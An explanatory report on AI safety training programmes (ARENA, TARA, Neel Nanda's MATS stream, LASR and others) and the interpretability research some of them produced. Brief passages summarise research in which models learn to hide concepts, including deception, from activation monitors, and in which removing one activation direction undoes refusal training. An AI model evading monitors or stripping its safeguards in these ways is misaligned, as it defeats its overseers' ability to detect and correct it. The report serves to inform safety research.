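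The course may still affect careers more than this suggests, since hiring takes months and the last day is too early to see much. Earlier participants have gone on to MATS and other fellowships, and to jobs at organisations such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. Soon after the 2023 course, OpenAI hired one participant, and another reached the final round at DeepMind. But even a full record of later careers would be hard to interpret, because ARENA deliberately admits people who are likely to go into AI safety, and many of them would presumably have done so without the course. Following up strong applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better estimate of the course's effect. There should be plenty of these applicants, since ARENA rejects hundreds of people in each round.

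Participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them also rose, from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. For people considering leaving an academic career, five weeks was a fairly small commitment to find out whether the field suited them.

### Taking the course without going to London

By autumn 2023, more than 2,800 people had visited the website with the exercises, and over 300 had joined a chat group for people studying them. Nanda's MATS stream used the exercises in its training phase, and 6 of 15 participants put them among their three most helpful resources. Organisers of other courses also asked to use the material. It is unclear how many people finish the curriculum alone. In 2026, one reader who welcomed the new exercises said they had started the course, stalled and taken a long break.

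The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, or TARA, is for people in that position who can't leave a job or family for five weeks. Its pilot ran in Sydney and Melbourne on 14 Saturdays from March to May 2025. The organisers say they used ARENA's curriculum with permission and covered about one ARENA day each week. The whole curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at that rate, so they left out reinforcement learning. They spent five Saturdays on transformers and interpretability, the same number of days as ARENA, then three on evaluations and three on a project. Participants worked in pairs with help from a remote teaching assistant, and studied for nearly three and a half hours a week outside the Saturday sessions.

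TARA's pilot was much easier to get into. It admitted 21 of 46 applicants based on their application forms alone, though it later said it would consider adding a coding test and an interview. Some participants had felt that gaps in skill between partners held them back. Each participant paid a deposit of 150 Australian dollars, and the 19 who attended at least ten sessions and completed a project got 165 back.

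Those 19 put their chance of finishing the ARENA curriculum alone at 41.8 per cent on average. These are guesses, like ARENA's figures, and the final survey didn't include the two people who dropped out. Still, the result fits the view that people mainly need a reason to keep going, which a weekly appointment and a deposit can provide at a low price. The pilot cost about 900 Australian dollars per participant, although the venues were free and volunteers did much of the organising.

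TARA expanded to more cities in the Asia-Pacific region in 2026, still using ARENA's material. Its description of the course now includes reinforcement learning. During the year, *Zac Broeren's Quick takes* advertised for people to teach a second round. In its call for the first round, TARA reported that six months after the pilot, 29 per cent of participants had won places on further fellowships and 29 per cent had moved into AI safety roles. It didn't say how many people had responded or whether the two groups overlapped. If the percentages refer to everyone the pilot admitted, each represents six people.

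## Neel Nanda's MATS stream: from a 12-hour task to a conference paper

Unlike ARENA's participants, applicants to Neel Nanda's stream have to start with an unanswered question and see how far they get in about 12 hours. The best of them go on to write a paper with him at MATS, an AI safety fellowship that calls each mentor's group a stream. Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has run his stream since about late 2022, at first in the evenings. Nearly all the figures on what the stream has achieved come from him.

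### How the selection works

In the round that opened in August 2025, applicants chose a problem in mechanistic interpretability, worked on it for about 12 hours (20 at most) and sent Nanda a write-up. They could spend up to two more hours on an executive summary. General study beforehand didn't count towards the limit, so someone new to the field could first spend weeks on tutorials. Applicants could also submit research they had already done, but Nanda held it to a higher standard.

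About 32 people then joined the exploration phase, which lasted five weeks and was paid and online. The first three weeks were part-time preparation, and participants could choose to read papers, go to talks or try projects of a few days with each other. In the last two weeks they worked full-time in pairs on a research sprint, and Nanda chose about eight people for the next phase, based largely on the results.

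Those eight would spend 12 weeks in Berkeley, again working in pairs, and each pair would write a paper. Nanda planned to meet each pair for an hour and a half a week and give some help by text message between meetings. Fellows often stay for an optional extension of 3 to 12 months to finish the paper, and some write a second.

The next round had the same structure, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025), an announcement from MATS's operations staff.

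| Stage | Round opened in August 2025 | Summer 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| Task due | 29 August 2025 | 23 December 2025 |
| Decisions | 16 September | about 12 January 2026 |
| Exploration phase (about 32 people) | 29 September to 31 October | 2 February to 6 March |
| Decisions | 6 November | mid-March |
| Research phase (about 8 people) | 5 January to 27 March 2026 | 1 June to 21 August |

For the 12 weeks of summer 2026, MATS offered fellows a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which seems to describe an earlier round, lists the pay for the five online weeks as $4,200 in one place and $4,800 in another.

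The number of people who do the task is also unclear. MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants to the whole fellowship that summer, but Nanda's selection ran separately, so this figure isn't a guide to the odds of getting into his stream. The odds are known only for the sprint, after which about one participant in four continues.

### What Nanda looks for in the task

Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. The applicant proposes a hypothesis about a model, collects evidence for and against it, and explains the result clearly. Nanda looks for technical skill, clear writing, truth-seeking, scepticism and what he calls taste, which means choosing interesting problems and making good decisions while working on them.

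A degree or a coding test is little evidence of some of these. An excellent programmer may still believe the first pattern they find. In a 12-hour project, applicants soon get results that could mean several things, and Nanda can see whether they looked for a simpler explanation or just wrote up the exciting one. He also thinks the task simulates research fairly realistically, so applicants find out whether they like it.

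This is why Nanda gives credentials less weight. He says he wants the most promising people, not those who look best on paper, though he admits his judgements are still "super noisy". Of the 33 fellows whose backgrounds he lists from his four most recent cohorts, seven were undergraduates, five were former software engineers and two were quantitative traders. But 13 were doing or had done graduate study or postdoctoral research in machine learning, so people with conventional credentials still do well.

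MATS's own data suggest that Nanda does pick different people. For summer 2026, MATS screened applicants centrally for the first time, using a language model to grade their research experience, technical ability and soft skills. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* looks at 23 of Nanda's trainees who also went through this screening. Fourteen scored too low to pass, but at least one stream later ranked eight of them (57 per cent), which meant an offer or a place on the waiting list. Of the nine who passed, streams ranked five (56 per cent). Streams ranked 19 per cent of all the applicants for empirical research who reached the final stage.

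These numbers are small, and MATS points out that some of the rankings may have come from Nanda's own stream. If so, they mostly reflect Nanda's agreement with his own judgments. The data show that his judgments of who is promising differ from the central screen's, but not which are right. In the same set of analyses, MATS found that a standard coding test predicted admission in three cohorts but not how mentors later rated the fellows. Nobody has published a similar check of Nanda's task, because the analysis of individual streams left his out.

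### Why applicants may use language models

Nanda strongly recommends that applicants use language models. He wants to know how well applicants would do as researchers, and researchers use these tools. In August 2025 he suggested an AI code editor for programming and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for other questions. He also supplied a text file of about 600,000 tokens for applicants to load into the model. The file contained important papers, tutorials and the source code of the main libraries. Applicants remained responsible for the quality of what they sent, and he warned that he would reject documents that read like "LLM slop".

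MATS's general rule is almost the opposite. MATS says applicants may not use a language model to write any part of an application unless a particular test or form allows it, and it may disqualify those who do. The two rules suit different purposes, since a personal statement is supposed to be about the applicant and Nanda's task is a sample of work. However, as models get better at running experiments, Nanda can learn less about an applicant from competent results. He presumably has to rely more on which question the applicant chose and what they did when the evidence was ambiguous.

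### What a mentor adds in 90 minutes a week

Nanda divides research into the daily work of coding and running experiments, which fellows do themselves, and judgements that are harder to learn because feedback is poor. It can take months to find out that a problem was a bad choice, and even then the reason may not be obvious. But a mentor who already has this judgement can use it in minutes, and so can contribute a lot in a short meeting.

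The first such judgement is strategy, which includes choosing a good problem, deciding which of several leads to follow and knowing when to abandon a dead end. Another is experimental design, where a mentor can suggest a cleaner test, think of another explanation for a result, or tell the fellows that their evidence is good enough. Nanda also points them to papers and techniques they have missed, so they don't repeat existing work. He gave this kind of help when he corrected Alex Foote's method after the first interpretability hackathon.

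In an August 2023 interview with The Inside View, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda described mentoring nine people at once and spending about two hours a week on each project. He called himself fairly hands-off and said he was surprised by how little of his time good research needed. He also thought mentoring had helped his career because he was learning to lead a team.

Nanda meets a pair of fellows for an hour and a half a week, or 18 hours over 12 weeks. In that time, two fellows working 40 hours a week put in 960 hours, about 53 for each hour with him. Critics thought the novices in Redwood's REMIX had too little mentorship. Nanda can probably supervise his fellows this little because they have already shown twice, in the task and in the sprint, that they can do research mostly on their own. By his account, past fellows found him motivating and good at finding flaws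 in their work, but also blunt and inclined to expect independence.

### Copy suppression

One of the stream's early papers, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), explained a puzzling part of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 Small, the two "negative" name mover heads that make the right name less likely. It examined what one of them, head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), does in ordinary text, and found that the head mainly stops the model from repeating words too readily.

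The mechanism has three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a word that is already in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love" again.
2. The head attends to the earlier copy of the predicted word.
3. It lowers that word's logit, which makes other words, such as "war", more probable.

McDougall and colleagues first looked for this in web text similar to GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5 per cent of predictions where the head was most useful, and 80 per cent of the sample met their criteria for all three steps. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head suppresses a second "Adobe", where the correct next word is "passwords".

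They then examined the head's weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how attending to it would change every logit. For 84.7 per cent of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. They also calculated that, when the model was predicting a given word, the head would attend most to that same word in 95.7 per cent of cases.

The head seems to respond to what the model is about to predict. The second result could also have arisen because GPT-2 uses the same table of numbers to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so the head might just match similar representations. To test this, the team replaced the predictions with the representations of ordinary input tokens, and the matches became much weaker.

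Their last test was to delete everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, the head could use only the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and could only lower the logits of those same tokens. The researchers replaced the rest of its output with an average. They measured the damage by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is 0 if the two are identical. The score is

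effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept / divergence with the head's direct effect averaged out)

Suppose averaging out the head moves the model's predictions by 0.100, and keeping only copy suppression moves them by 0.023. The score is then 1 − 0.023/0.100, or 77 per cent. The actual score was 76.9 per cent over the web text, and 88.1 per cent on the 1 per cent of predictions where the head mattered most. Limiting only which tokens the head could use gave a score of 95.2 per cent, so most of the unexplained part lies in what the head writes to the output.

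This result is broader than the IOI circuit, which explains the model only on one kind of sentence, but it still covers only one of 144 heads. McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly, and they don't know why models develop such heads. The heads may correct overconfidence. Removing this head's direct effect was enough to turn GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

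The paper also helps explain why the model can do the IOI task without its name movers, which the hackathon team studying the backup heads had left open. The negative heads suppress a name only when something else is predicting it, so they suppress less once the name movers are gone. If a negative head normally takes 2 off the logit difference but then takes off only 0.5, the model gets back 1.5, as much as it would from a backup head rising from 0 to 1.5. The two negative heads together accounted for 39 per cent of the recovery. Backup heads instead attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it, so they attend more once the name movers stop.

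The work took place in the summer 2023 round of the fellowship, then called SERI MATS, with Nanda as main supervisor. He mentioned the forthcoming paper in the August interview, and it appeared in October. That was quick, but the team already had relevant experience. Callum McDougall had founded ARENA, and Arthur Conmy had co-written the original IOI paper and was first author of *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery*. Cody Rushing, at the University of Texas, had independently found copy suppression while studying the backup behaviour, and wrote that part of the paper.

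### Thought Anchors

Two years later, a typical project in the stream looked very different. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) examined which sentences in a reasoning model's working determine the outcome. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. A single answer can involve thousands of tokens, each depending on those before it, so tracing one prediction through the network's heads and neurons would explain very little of the answer.

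The model was a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. The researchers tested it ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems and chose ten hard ones that it got right between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each, they took one correct and one incorrect answer. The 20 answers averaged 144 sentences each, and GPT-4o sorted the sentences into types such as planning, recalling a fact and calculating.

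One way to find the important sentences is to stop the model after each one, make it answer immediately, and see how the answers change. This method ranks calculations as most important, even though a calculation may have been inevitable once the model had chosen a plan. It misses the plan's influence because it forces an answer before the model has carried the plan out.

Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model finish. For each sentence they did the following:

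1. Go back to the point just before the sentence and let the model continue from there to a final answer, 100 times.
2. Do the same from the point just after the sentence, so that every continuation includes it.
3. From the first set, drop the continuations where the model wrote a new sentence with much the same meaning. They say little about what would have happened without the original.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets, using KL divergence. The larger the difference, the more the sentence mattered.

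By this measure, the most important sentences were usually those where the model made a plan or expressed doubt and reconsidered ("Wait..."). These two types made up only about 30 per cent of the text. Calculations, the most common type, mattered less. The researchers call sentences with outsized influence "thought anchors".

One problem, finding how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows the difference. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits needs four bits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations that reached the right answer steadily fell. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal. That sentence contains no answer, so forcing the model to answer immediately misses its importance. The model then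 calculated that the number is 419,430, which lies between 2^18 and 2^19 and so has 19 binary digits. Because this conflicted with its first answer, it checked its arithmetic and found that it had counted a leading zero.

The other two methods use the model's internals. Some attention heads, which the researchers called receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The 16 most concentrated heads tended to focus on the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. Sentences about planning, doubt and checking received the most attention from these heads, and calculations received very little. In the last method, the team blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. In the binary problem, this linked the sentence about rechecking the first answer to the point,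 31 sentences later, where the model's reasoning identified the conflict.

The evidence that the three methods agree is weaker than the case study suggests. The correlation between a sentence's importance in the resampling test and the attention it got from receiver heads averaged only 0.22. For the attention-blocking method, the average correlation with resampling was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. Bogdan and colleagues consider these values substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. They also call the work preliminary. A sentence's position affects how much attention it gets, and blocking attention to a sentence puts the model in conditions absent from its training. The resampling result is the most convincing, since it depends only on what the model writes.

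The team labelled the sentences in April and May 2025 and released the paper in June, thanking MATS and the other members of Nanda's stream. Paul Bogdan, at Duke University, and Uzay Macar did the engineering and most of the daily research, but Conmy, by then a supervisor himself, came up with the idea for the resampling method. The fellows could produce a paper quickly partly because someone experienced gave them a good question and a way to study it.

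### From circuits to behaviour

The copy-suppression team explained a single component of a small model, mostly by studying its weights. Bogdan and Macar could have run their main experiment without access to the model's weights, as long as they could choose where it resumed writing. Other papers from the stream fall in between. One showed that removing a single direction from a model's activations stops it from refusing harmful requests, which makes safety training easy to undo. Another used sparse autoencoders to find out how a model recognises people and things it knows facts about.

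Nanda has changed what he wants to supervise. *Neel Nanda*, the stream's page on the MATS site, dates his growing pessimism about fully reverse-engineering models to mid-2024. In the August 2025 round, he told applicants he was most interested in models' high-level behaviour and practical uses of interpretability, and now set a higher bar for basic science. MATS's 2026 description includes simple methods such as reading and editing a model's written reasoning. Applicants could still choose any problem, but one that matched his interests had a better chance.

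The change makes some projects easier to start, because a newcomer can read a model's reasoning without first learning how attention heads work. But these projects also need more computing. A patching sweep over GPT-2 Small takes a few thousand runs that each predict one token. Resampling an average text in *Thought Anchors*, at 100 continuations per sentence, takes about 14,400 runs, many of them thousands of tokens long. That is more than a free online notebook can handle, so the fellowship's computing budget matters more.

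### Results by Nanda's own count

By August 2025, Nanda said he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers, with 15 at top conferences. Seven former fellows were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours used similar figures to introduce him in an interview that year. MATS has since said that he has worked with about 60 people.

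The best evidence that beginners can succeed comes from MATS 8.0, the cohort before the August 2025 round. Five of the eight fellows had little or no prior experience with mechanistic interpretability. Halfway through, some of the five had contributed to research on emergent misalignment, and others had worked on new ways to study reasoning models. Nanda chose these examples himself while he was recruiting.

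The exploration phase also helped people Nanda didn't choose. In MATS 8.0, five of them found another mentor in the fellowship through it, and he helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers. If that phase was as large as the next one, about 24 people left after the sprint, so between a third and two fifths of them got help with papers. Conmy, now at Anthropic, has his own stream and, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, will interview sprint participants whom Nanda can't take.

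Some of Nanda's claims about publication in the same announcement don't quite match. He wrote that all recent fellows had published a paper at a top conference as joint first author, that almost all had, and that the typical fellow does. He also noted that many of the 30 papers were too recent to have finished peer review. It is safe to say that most fellows publish, but the exact share is unclear.

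It is also hard to tell how much of this the stream caused. Conmy and Josh Engels both had several good papers before they joined. They told Nanda that he still added a fair amount, but they would surely have published without him. Even the newcomers had been selected through a task and a sprint designed to find people who would do well. Comparing participants with people who narrowly missed a place would probably understate the stream's effect, because Nanda already helps some of those people write papers.

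Published papers can also be wrong. One of the stream's first papers proposed that small networks use a particular algorithm to combine permutations (reorderings of a set). In the Inside View interview, Nanda said that later research suggested the algorithm "might have just been completely wrong", and that he hadn't yet read the rebuttal.

### What it costs the applicants

Nanda is open about the drawbacks, the most obvious of which is the unpaid work. Every hundred applicants spend about 1,200 hours on the task in total, and most presumably get no further. He has tried to make the task worthwhile even for them, and says that some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed it so much that they decided to pursue research. He advises people not to apply if the task doesn't appeal to them.

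The exploration phase is paid, but most participants know they probably won't continue, and Nanda says some find this very stressful. Participants also have to look for good partners among the people they are competing with, though he reports that they are generally friendly and cooperative. The median participant rated the five weeks as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, but they had all wanted to take part, and Nanda doesn't say how many answered.

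There is little structure, and one mentor for more than 30 people. Unlike ARENA's participants, Nanda's have to decide for themselves what to learn and when to stop learning and start a project. He says this is great for some people and works poorly for others.

People with full-time jobs could perhaps fit the first three weeks around work, but the sprint takes two full weeks, and anyone who gets through it then needs three months free. In both recent rounds, successful participants also had to wait two or three months between the sprint and the research phase. Most of the online events take place between 5 and 8 pm in the UK, which is between 1 and 4 am in Tokyo for most of October, although Nanda says people can get a lot out of the online phase without attending them.

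## Interpretability across MATS and other fellowships

Nanda's stream is one of many at MATS, which has had 631 participants since late 2021, by its own count. The first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and seven mentors and ran for five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. Four years later, MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to its *Summer 2026* page. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced a move to three cohorts a year. As the programme grew, its staff had to decide how much of it to devote to interpretability.

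### How the fellowship works

Each stream has one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors choose their own fellows, and MATS provides money, housing, offices and staff. Mentors vary widely in how much they direct the research. In a survey reported in the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, about a quarter of fellows had complete control over their research direction, another quarter worked on a project their mentor had assigned or listed, and the rest were somewhere in between.

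Since winter 2023–24, fellows have also had research managers, who meet each fellow every week, ask what is holding the project up, and pass the answers on to the mentor. MATS first tried this with fellows mentored by Ethan Perez, who said the manager's notes provided "almost all of the value" of his own individual check-ins.

The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, during which MATS expects them to turn their results into publications. About three quarters of fellows continue, according to *Applying to MATS*, and the extension makes up roughly 60 per cent of all the time fellows spend at MATS.

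### The winter 2023–24 cohort

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Kidd and Vaughan, 2024), written by people who worked on the programme, describes the cohort that led MATS to change its approach to interpretability. MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants (15 per cent), whom it then called scholars rather than fellows. Acceptance rates for individual mentors ranged from 2.6 to 33 per cent. There were 20 mentors according to the retrospective's summary, but 23 according to its full list. Most scholars spent ten weeks at Lighthaven, a renovated inn in Berkeley. Many former scholars had said they would have come for less money, so MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which paid for about 18 more places.

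On average, MATS scholars rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 9.2 out of 10 and its mentorship at 8.1. Mentorship was the most valuable part for 38 per cent, and half of the rest chose their peers. Scholars rated their technical skills 1.5 points higher at the end than at the start, and their research taste 1.4 points higher. ARENA's participants report larger gains in interpretability, of 2.4 to 3.3 points, but the scales differ. On MATS's scale for technical skills, a 5 already meant an average researcher in the area.

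Mentors thought that 43 of the 56 scholars they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, and that 23 could get an offer from a safety team at an AI company. The mentors making these forecasts had picked the scholars themselves. The scholars were less sure of their prospects, and over 60 per cent still considered their publication record an obstacle at the end of the programme.

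Two of the papers that MATS lists for this cohort returned to circuits that earlier newcomers had studied. One was the greater-than circuit, which GPT-2 Small uses to compare two years. Hanna and colleagues had found it hard to explain how the neurons in this circuit make the comparison. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained transcoders, which are wider layers that learn to imitate a model's original layers of neurons with only a few features active at a time. This lets researchers trace a computation through features they can interpret. The transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and the team used them to learn more about the greater-than circuit.

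The other paper, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, searched for the inputs on which a circuit's predictions differed most from those of the full model. The published circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) behaved quite differently from GPT-2 on some ordinary sentences of the kind it was meant to explain, a failure that an average score can hide.

### Why MATS cut back

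Just over half of the cohort's final presentations featured interpretability of some kind, and 37 per cent featured mechanistic interpretability. One reason was the size of Nanda's stream, which had ten of the 63 scholars.

Drew and colleagues considered this too much, though they didn't argue that the research was poor. MATS supports mentors with different agendas because some agendas will probably fail. It is also large enough that favouring one style of research could unintentionally steer the rest of the field. MATS estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers, so a cohort of 60 was equivalent to 12 per cent of them. For the next cohort, it planned to support more research on evaluations, scalable oversight (how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves) and control (how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm).

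Akash, a commenter who works in AI policy, thought the mentor pool would still contain too much interpretability and too little governance. Kidd had attributed scholars' interest in jobs at the big AI companies partly to their research. Akash replied that MATS chooses both the mentors and the scholars, so it has a lot of influence over what they want to work on. Kidd answered that governance mentors were hard to find, and that seven of the 25 researchers MATS had approached had expressed interest. Interpretability was still the most popular area among both applicants and prospective mentors, so a programme that accepted the best people who applied would probably end up with a lot of it.

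MATS also decided to give more applicants a coding test. It had hired CodeSignal to run the tests but could afford them for only 20 to 32 per cent of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read every application to decide who should take one. Testing applicants first would let mentors spend their time on those who passed. Some mentors also wanted stronger programmers, including one who had rejected an applicant with a perfect score.

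Later data cast doubt on the test. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's records, covers three cohorts from winter 2024–25 to winter 2026. In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, the successful one had the higher coding score 70 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the cohort. Among the fellows, however, the correlation between this score and mentors' later ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, which gives no evidence that higher scorers became better fellows. The test may be more useful than these correlations suggest, because people who got in with a low score presumably had other strengths, which would hide some of the benefit of programming skill.

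### What the portfolio looked like afterwards

The figures for interpretability's share measure different things, so they show only a rough trend.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | About 20% of final projects (mechanistic only) |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 44% of scholars' research; 37% of talks (mechanistic only) |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | 40 | 35% of scholars' research (planned) |
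| Winter 2024–25 | About 80 | About 40 | Lower among accepted mentors than among those who applied |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 8 of 34 empirical streams, not counting Nanda's |

Mechanistic interpretability's share of MATS participants nearly doubled between the first two cohorts. MATS planned a comparatively modest cut for summer 2024, when the cohort was also larger. If it kept to that plan, about 32 people worked on interpretability that summer, compared with about 28 the winter before, so a newcomer's chance of finding a place in the field did not necessarily fall with the share.

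The following winter, MATS changed how it chose mentors. Filan and Kidd (2025) report in *MATS mentor selection* that 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 scholars in total, while MATS expected to take 80. Twelve outside advisors rated the applicants, and usually four advisors rated each one. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, and chose some with averages of 5 to 7 to make the research more diverse. Filan and Kidd call this a "chain of trust", in which MATS picks advisors, advisors pick mentors, and mentors pick scholars.

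Relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied were accepted, while applicants in evaluations and control did well. But interpretability's share of scholars was higher than its share of mentors, so counting mentors or streams can understate how many fellows work on it. A commenter objected that outsiders couldn't check a chain of anonymous advisors. MATS had kept the advisors' names private to get honest ratings, but later published some.

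The boundary between research areas has also become less clear. *Neural Chameleons*, a paper that MATS lists for the winter 2024–25 cohort, studied monitors that check a model's activations for signs of concepts such as deception. The researchers trained models to hide harmless concepts, such as a language, whenever the prompt said that a monitor was checking for them. The models could then also hide deception, which they had not been trained to hide. This is control research, but it required interpretability methods.

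Interpretability no longer has its own track. The cohort that starts on 19 January 2027 has seven tracks, and interpretability is part of the empirical track, along with control, oversight, evaluations and several other subjects. The fellowship lasts 12 weeks and pays $6,400 a month. Technical tracks also provide up to $16,000 a month for computing.

### Getting into the empirical track

Applicants used to deal mainly with individual mentors. In 2025, according to *Apply to MATS 8.0*, candidates filled in a general form and then applied to particular mentors, who reviewed applications independently. Mentors could set their own questions. In winter 2023–24, one asked for applicants' favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, and another asked what one could learn about a model's training data from its outputs alone.

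*Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* dates the first central reviews to winter 2026 and a fully central process to that summer. For the 2027 cohort, MATS set out the following steps for the empirical track:

1. General application, due on 6 September 2026. Applicants described their background, wrote two long answers, named two referees and took a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning.
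2. Standardised assessments. Those who got through took one or two tests, covering research taste and technical skill. The coding test takes three to five hours.
3. Stream selection. Only then did the remaining applicants choose streams, rank them and answer the mentors' questions.
4. Mentor review. Mentors ranked their applicants, often after interviews or further tests, and MATS matched these rankings with the applicants' own. Offers were due by mid-November.

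*My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* (2026) describes the tests in the previous round, when applicants had about a week for both the tests and the stream applications. The research-taste test presented a fictional AI-related scenario and asked for hypotheses and the most useful follow-up work. The coding test involved writing checks for text produced by a language model. The applicant, who had no machine learning experience on their CV, scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, apparently near the bottom of the range. Eight of nine streams turned them down, but a team at OpenAI accepted them after a 25-minute interview. The applicant thought they were invited to interview mainly because of an essay. The process took them 35 to 40 hours, far more than the 12-hour project that Nanda's applicants do.

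A central test spares mentors hundreds of applications and gives every applicant the same task. Its weakness is that streams want different people. In summer 2026, MATS combined each empirical applicant's scores as follows:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Mathematics made up 20 per cent of the technical score, which was 35 per cent of the total, so it counted for 7 per cent overall. MATS multiplied the research score by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was distant from the streams they wanted. An applicant who scored 3 on everything would get 3 overall with directly relevant experience, but 2.4 with distant experience.

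The interpretability streams had other priorities. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, another of the unsigned analyses, estimates how each skill affected an applicant's odds of making a stream's shortlist. For interpretability, one standard deviation more in mathematics multiplied the odds by about 3.2, compared with 1.1 for software engineering. The estimates are imprecise because these streams ranked only 41 people. Still, a strong mathematician with little machine learning experience could plausibly have failed the central screen despite being what an interpretability mentor wanted. A mentor who selects alone, as Nanda still does, can accept that person, but every applicant then depends on one mentor's judgement.

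Central review has shown little sign so far of finding better fellows. According to MATS's records, mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in the four cohorts through winter 2026, and the partial central review that winter made no visible difference. Ratings for the first fully central round weren't yet available when the analysis came out in May 2026.

### Three other fellowships

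LASR Labs, in London, puts people in teams of three or four for 13 weeks. An experienced supervisor proposes the question, and each team works towards a paper. SPAR lasts about three months and is part-time and remote, so it is easier to combine with a degree or a job. Its mentors advertise projects, and people apply to specific ones. Some mentors work for more than one programme. Nina Panickssery, for example, was a MATS fellow in summer 2023 and has since supervised people at both MATS and SPAR.

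The Anthropic Fellows Program is full-time and lasted six months for its first cohort in 2025 and four months for later ones. Anthropic's researchers pitch projects, and fellows choose among them. Not every project produces a paper; in May 2025, two fellows released an open-source library for making attribution graphs, the diagrams of connected features that ARENA now teaches. One of the fellows was Michael Hanna, who had studied the greater-than circuit at REMIX. They worked with Decode Research, an organisation co-founded by a scholar from MATS's summer 2024 cohort.

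In all three programmes, someone experienced has usually framed the question before the fellows start. Fellows therefore get less practice at choosing problems, but have more time for experiments in a short programme.

### A is for Absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, a LASR team (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) asked whether the features in a sparse autoencoder mean what they seem to mean. Joseph Bloom, who supervised the team, had been a scholar in Nanda's stream the winter before.

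Nobody has a list of every text in which a feature should be active, so missed cases are usually hard to find. The team therefore chose a property with a known answer, the first letter of a word. They trained linear probes to read the first letter from a language model's activations and compared the probes with the autoencoder's features. Some features seemed to detect a single letter reliably. One was active on words starting with S, but not on a few of them, such as "short". On those words, a more specific feature was active. It had absorbed the information about the first letter, and its direction partly matched the probe's direction for S.

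The cause is the training itself, which rewards an autoencoder for reconstructing activations with as little total feature activity as possible. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a direction s and "is the word short" as a perpendicular direction w, both of length 1. The activation for "sand" is then s, and the activation for "short" is s + w. (This ignores everything else the model represents about the two words.) An autoencoder could handle them in two ways:

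| | Activity for "sand" | Activity for "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features for s and w | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| One feature for s, one for s + w | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second needs less activity. The second works only if the S feature switches off for "short", so training creates that exception. The same happens whenever one property always implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S".

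Someone who labelled this feature from the texts that activate it most would still write "starts with S", because none of those texts would show the exceptions. This hardly matters for spelling. But if a feature seemed to detect deception, and more specific features had absorbed a few kinds of it, a monitor relying on that feature would miss those kinds.

The team found absorption in hundreds of autoencoders, and changing their size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. The direct evidence comes mainly from spelling, where the right answers are known, though the argument about training is more general. Bart Bussmann, a MATS fellow in summer 2024, and colleagues later reduced the problem with nested autoencoders. In these, a small set of features has to reconstruct the activations by itself before larger sets add detail, so a general feature is less likely to develop exceptions that specific features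 cover.

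## Later problem lists and Nanda's 2025 self-study guide

In most fellowships, a mentor supplies the research question or helps choose it. People working alone have to find their own, and by mid-2024 the best-known source, Nanda's 2022 list, was a year and a half old. Other researchers published newer lists. In September 2025, Nanda published a long self-study guide that focuses more on how to do research than on which problems to pick.

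### Apollo Research's spare projects

In July 2024, the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a list of project ideas because it had come up with more than it could pursue while choosing its next projects. The team wrote that earlier lists, including Nanda's, had been very useful to people entering the field, but that many of Nanda's problems were no longer at the frontier of research.

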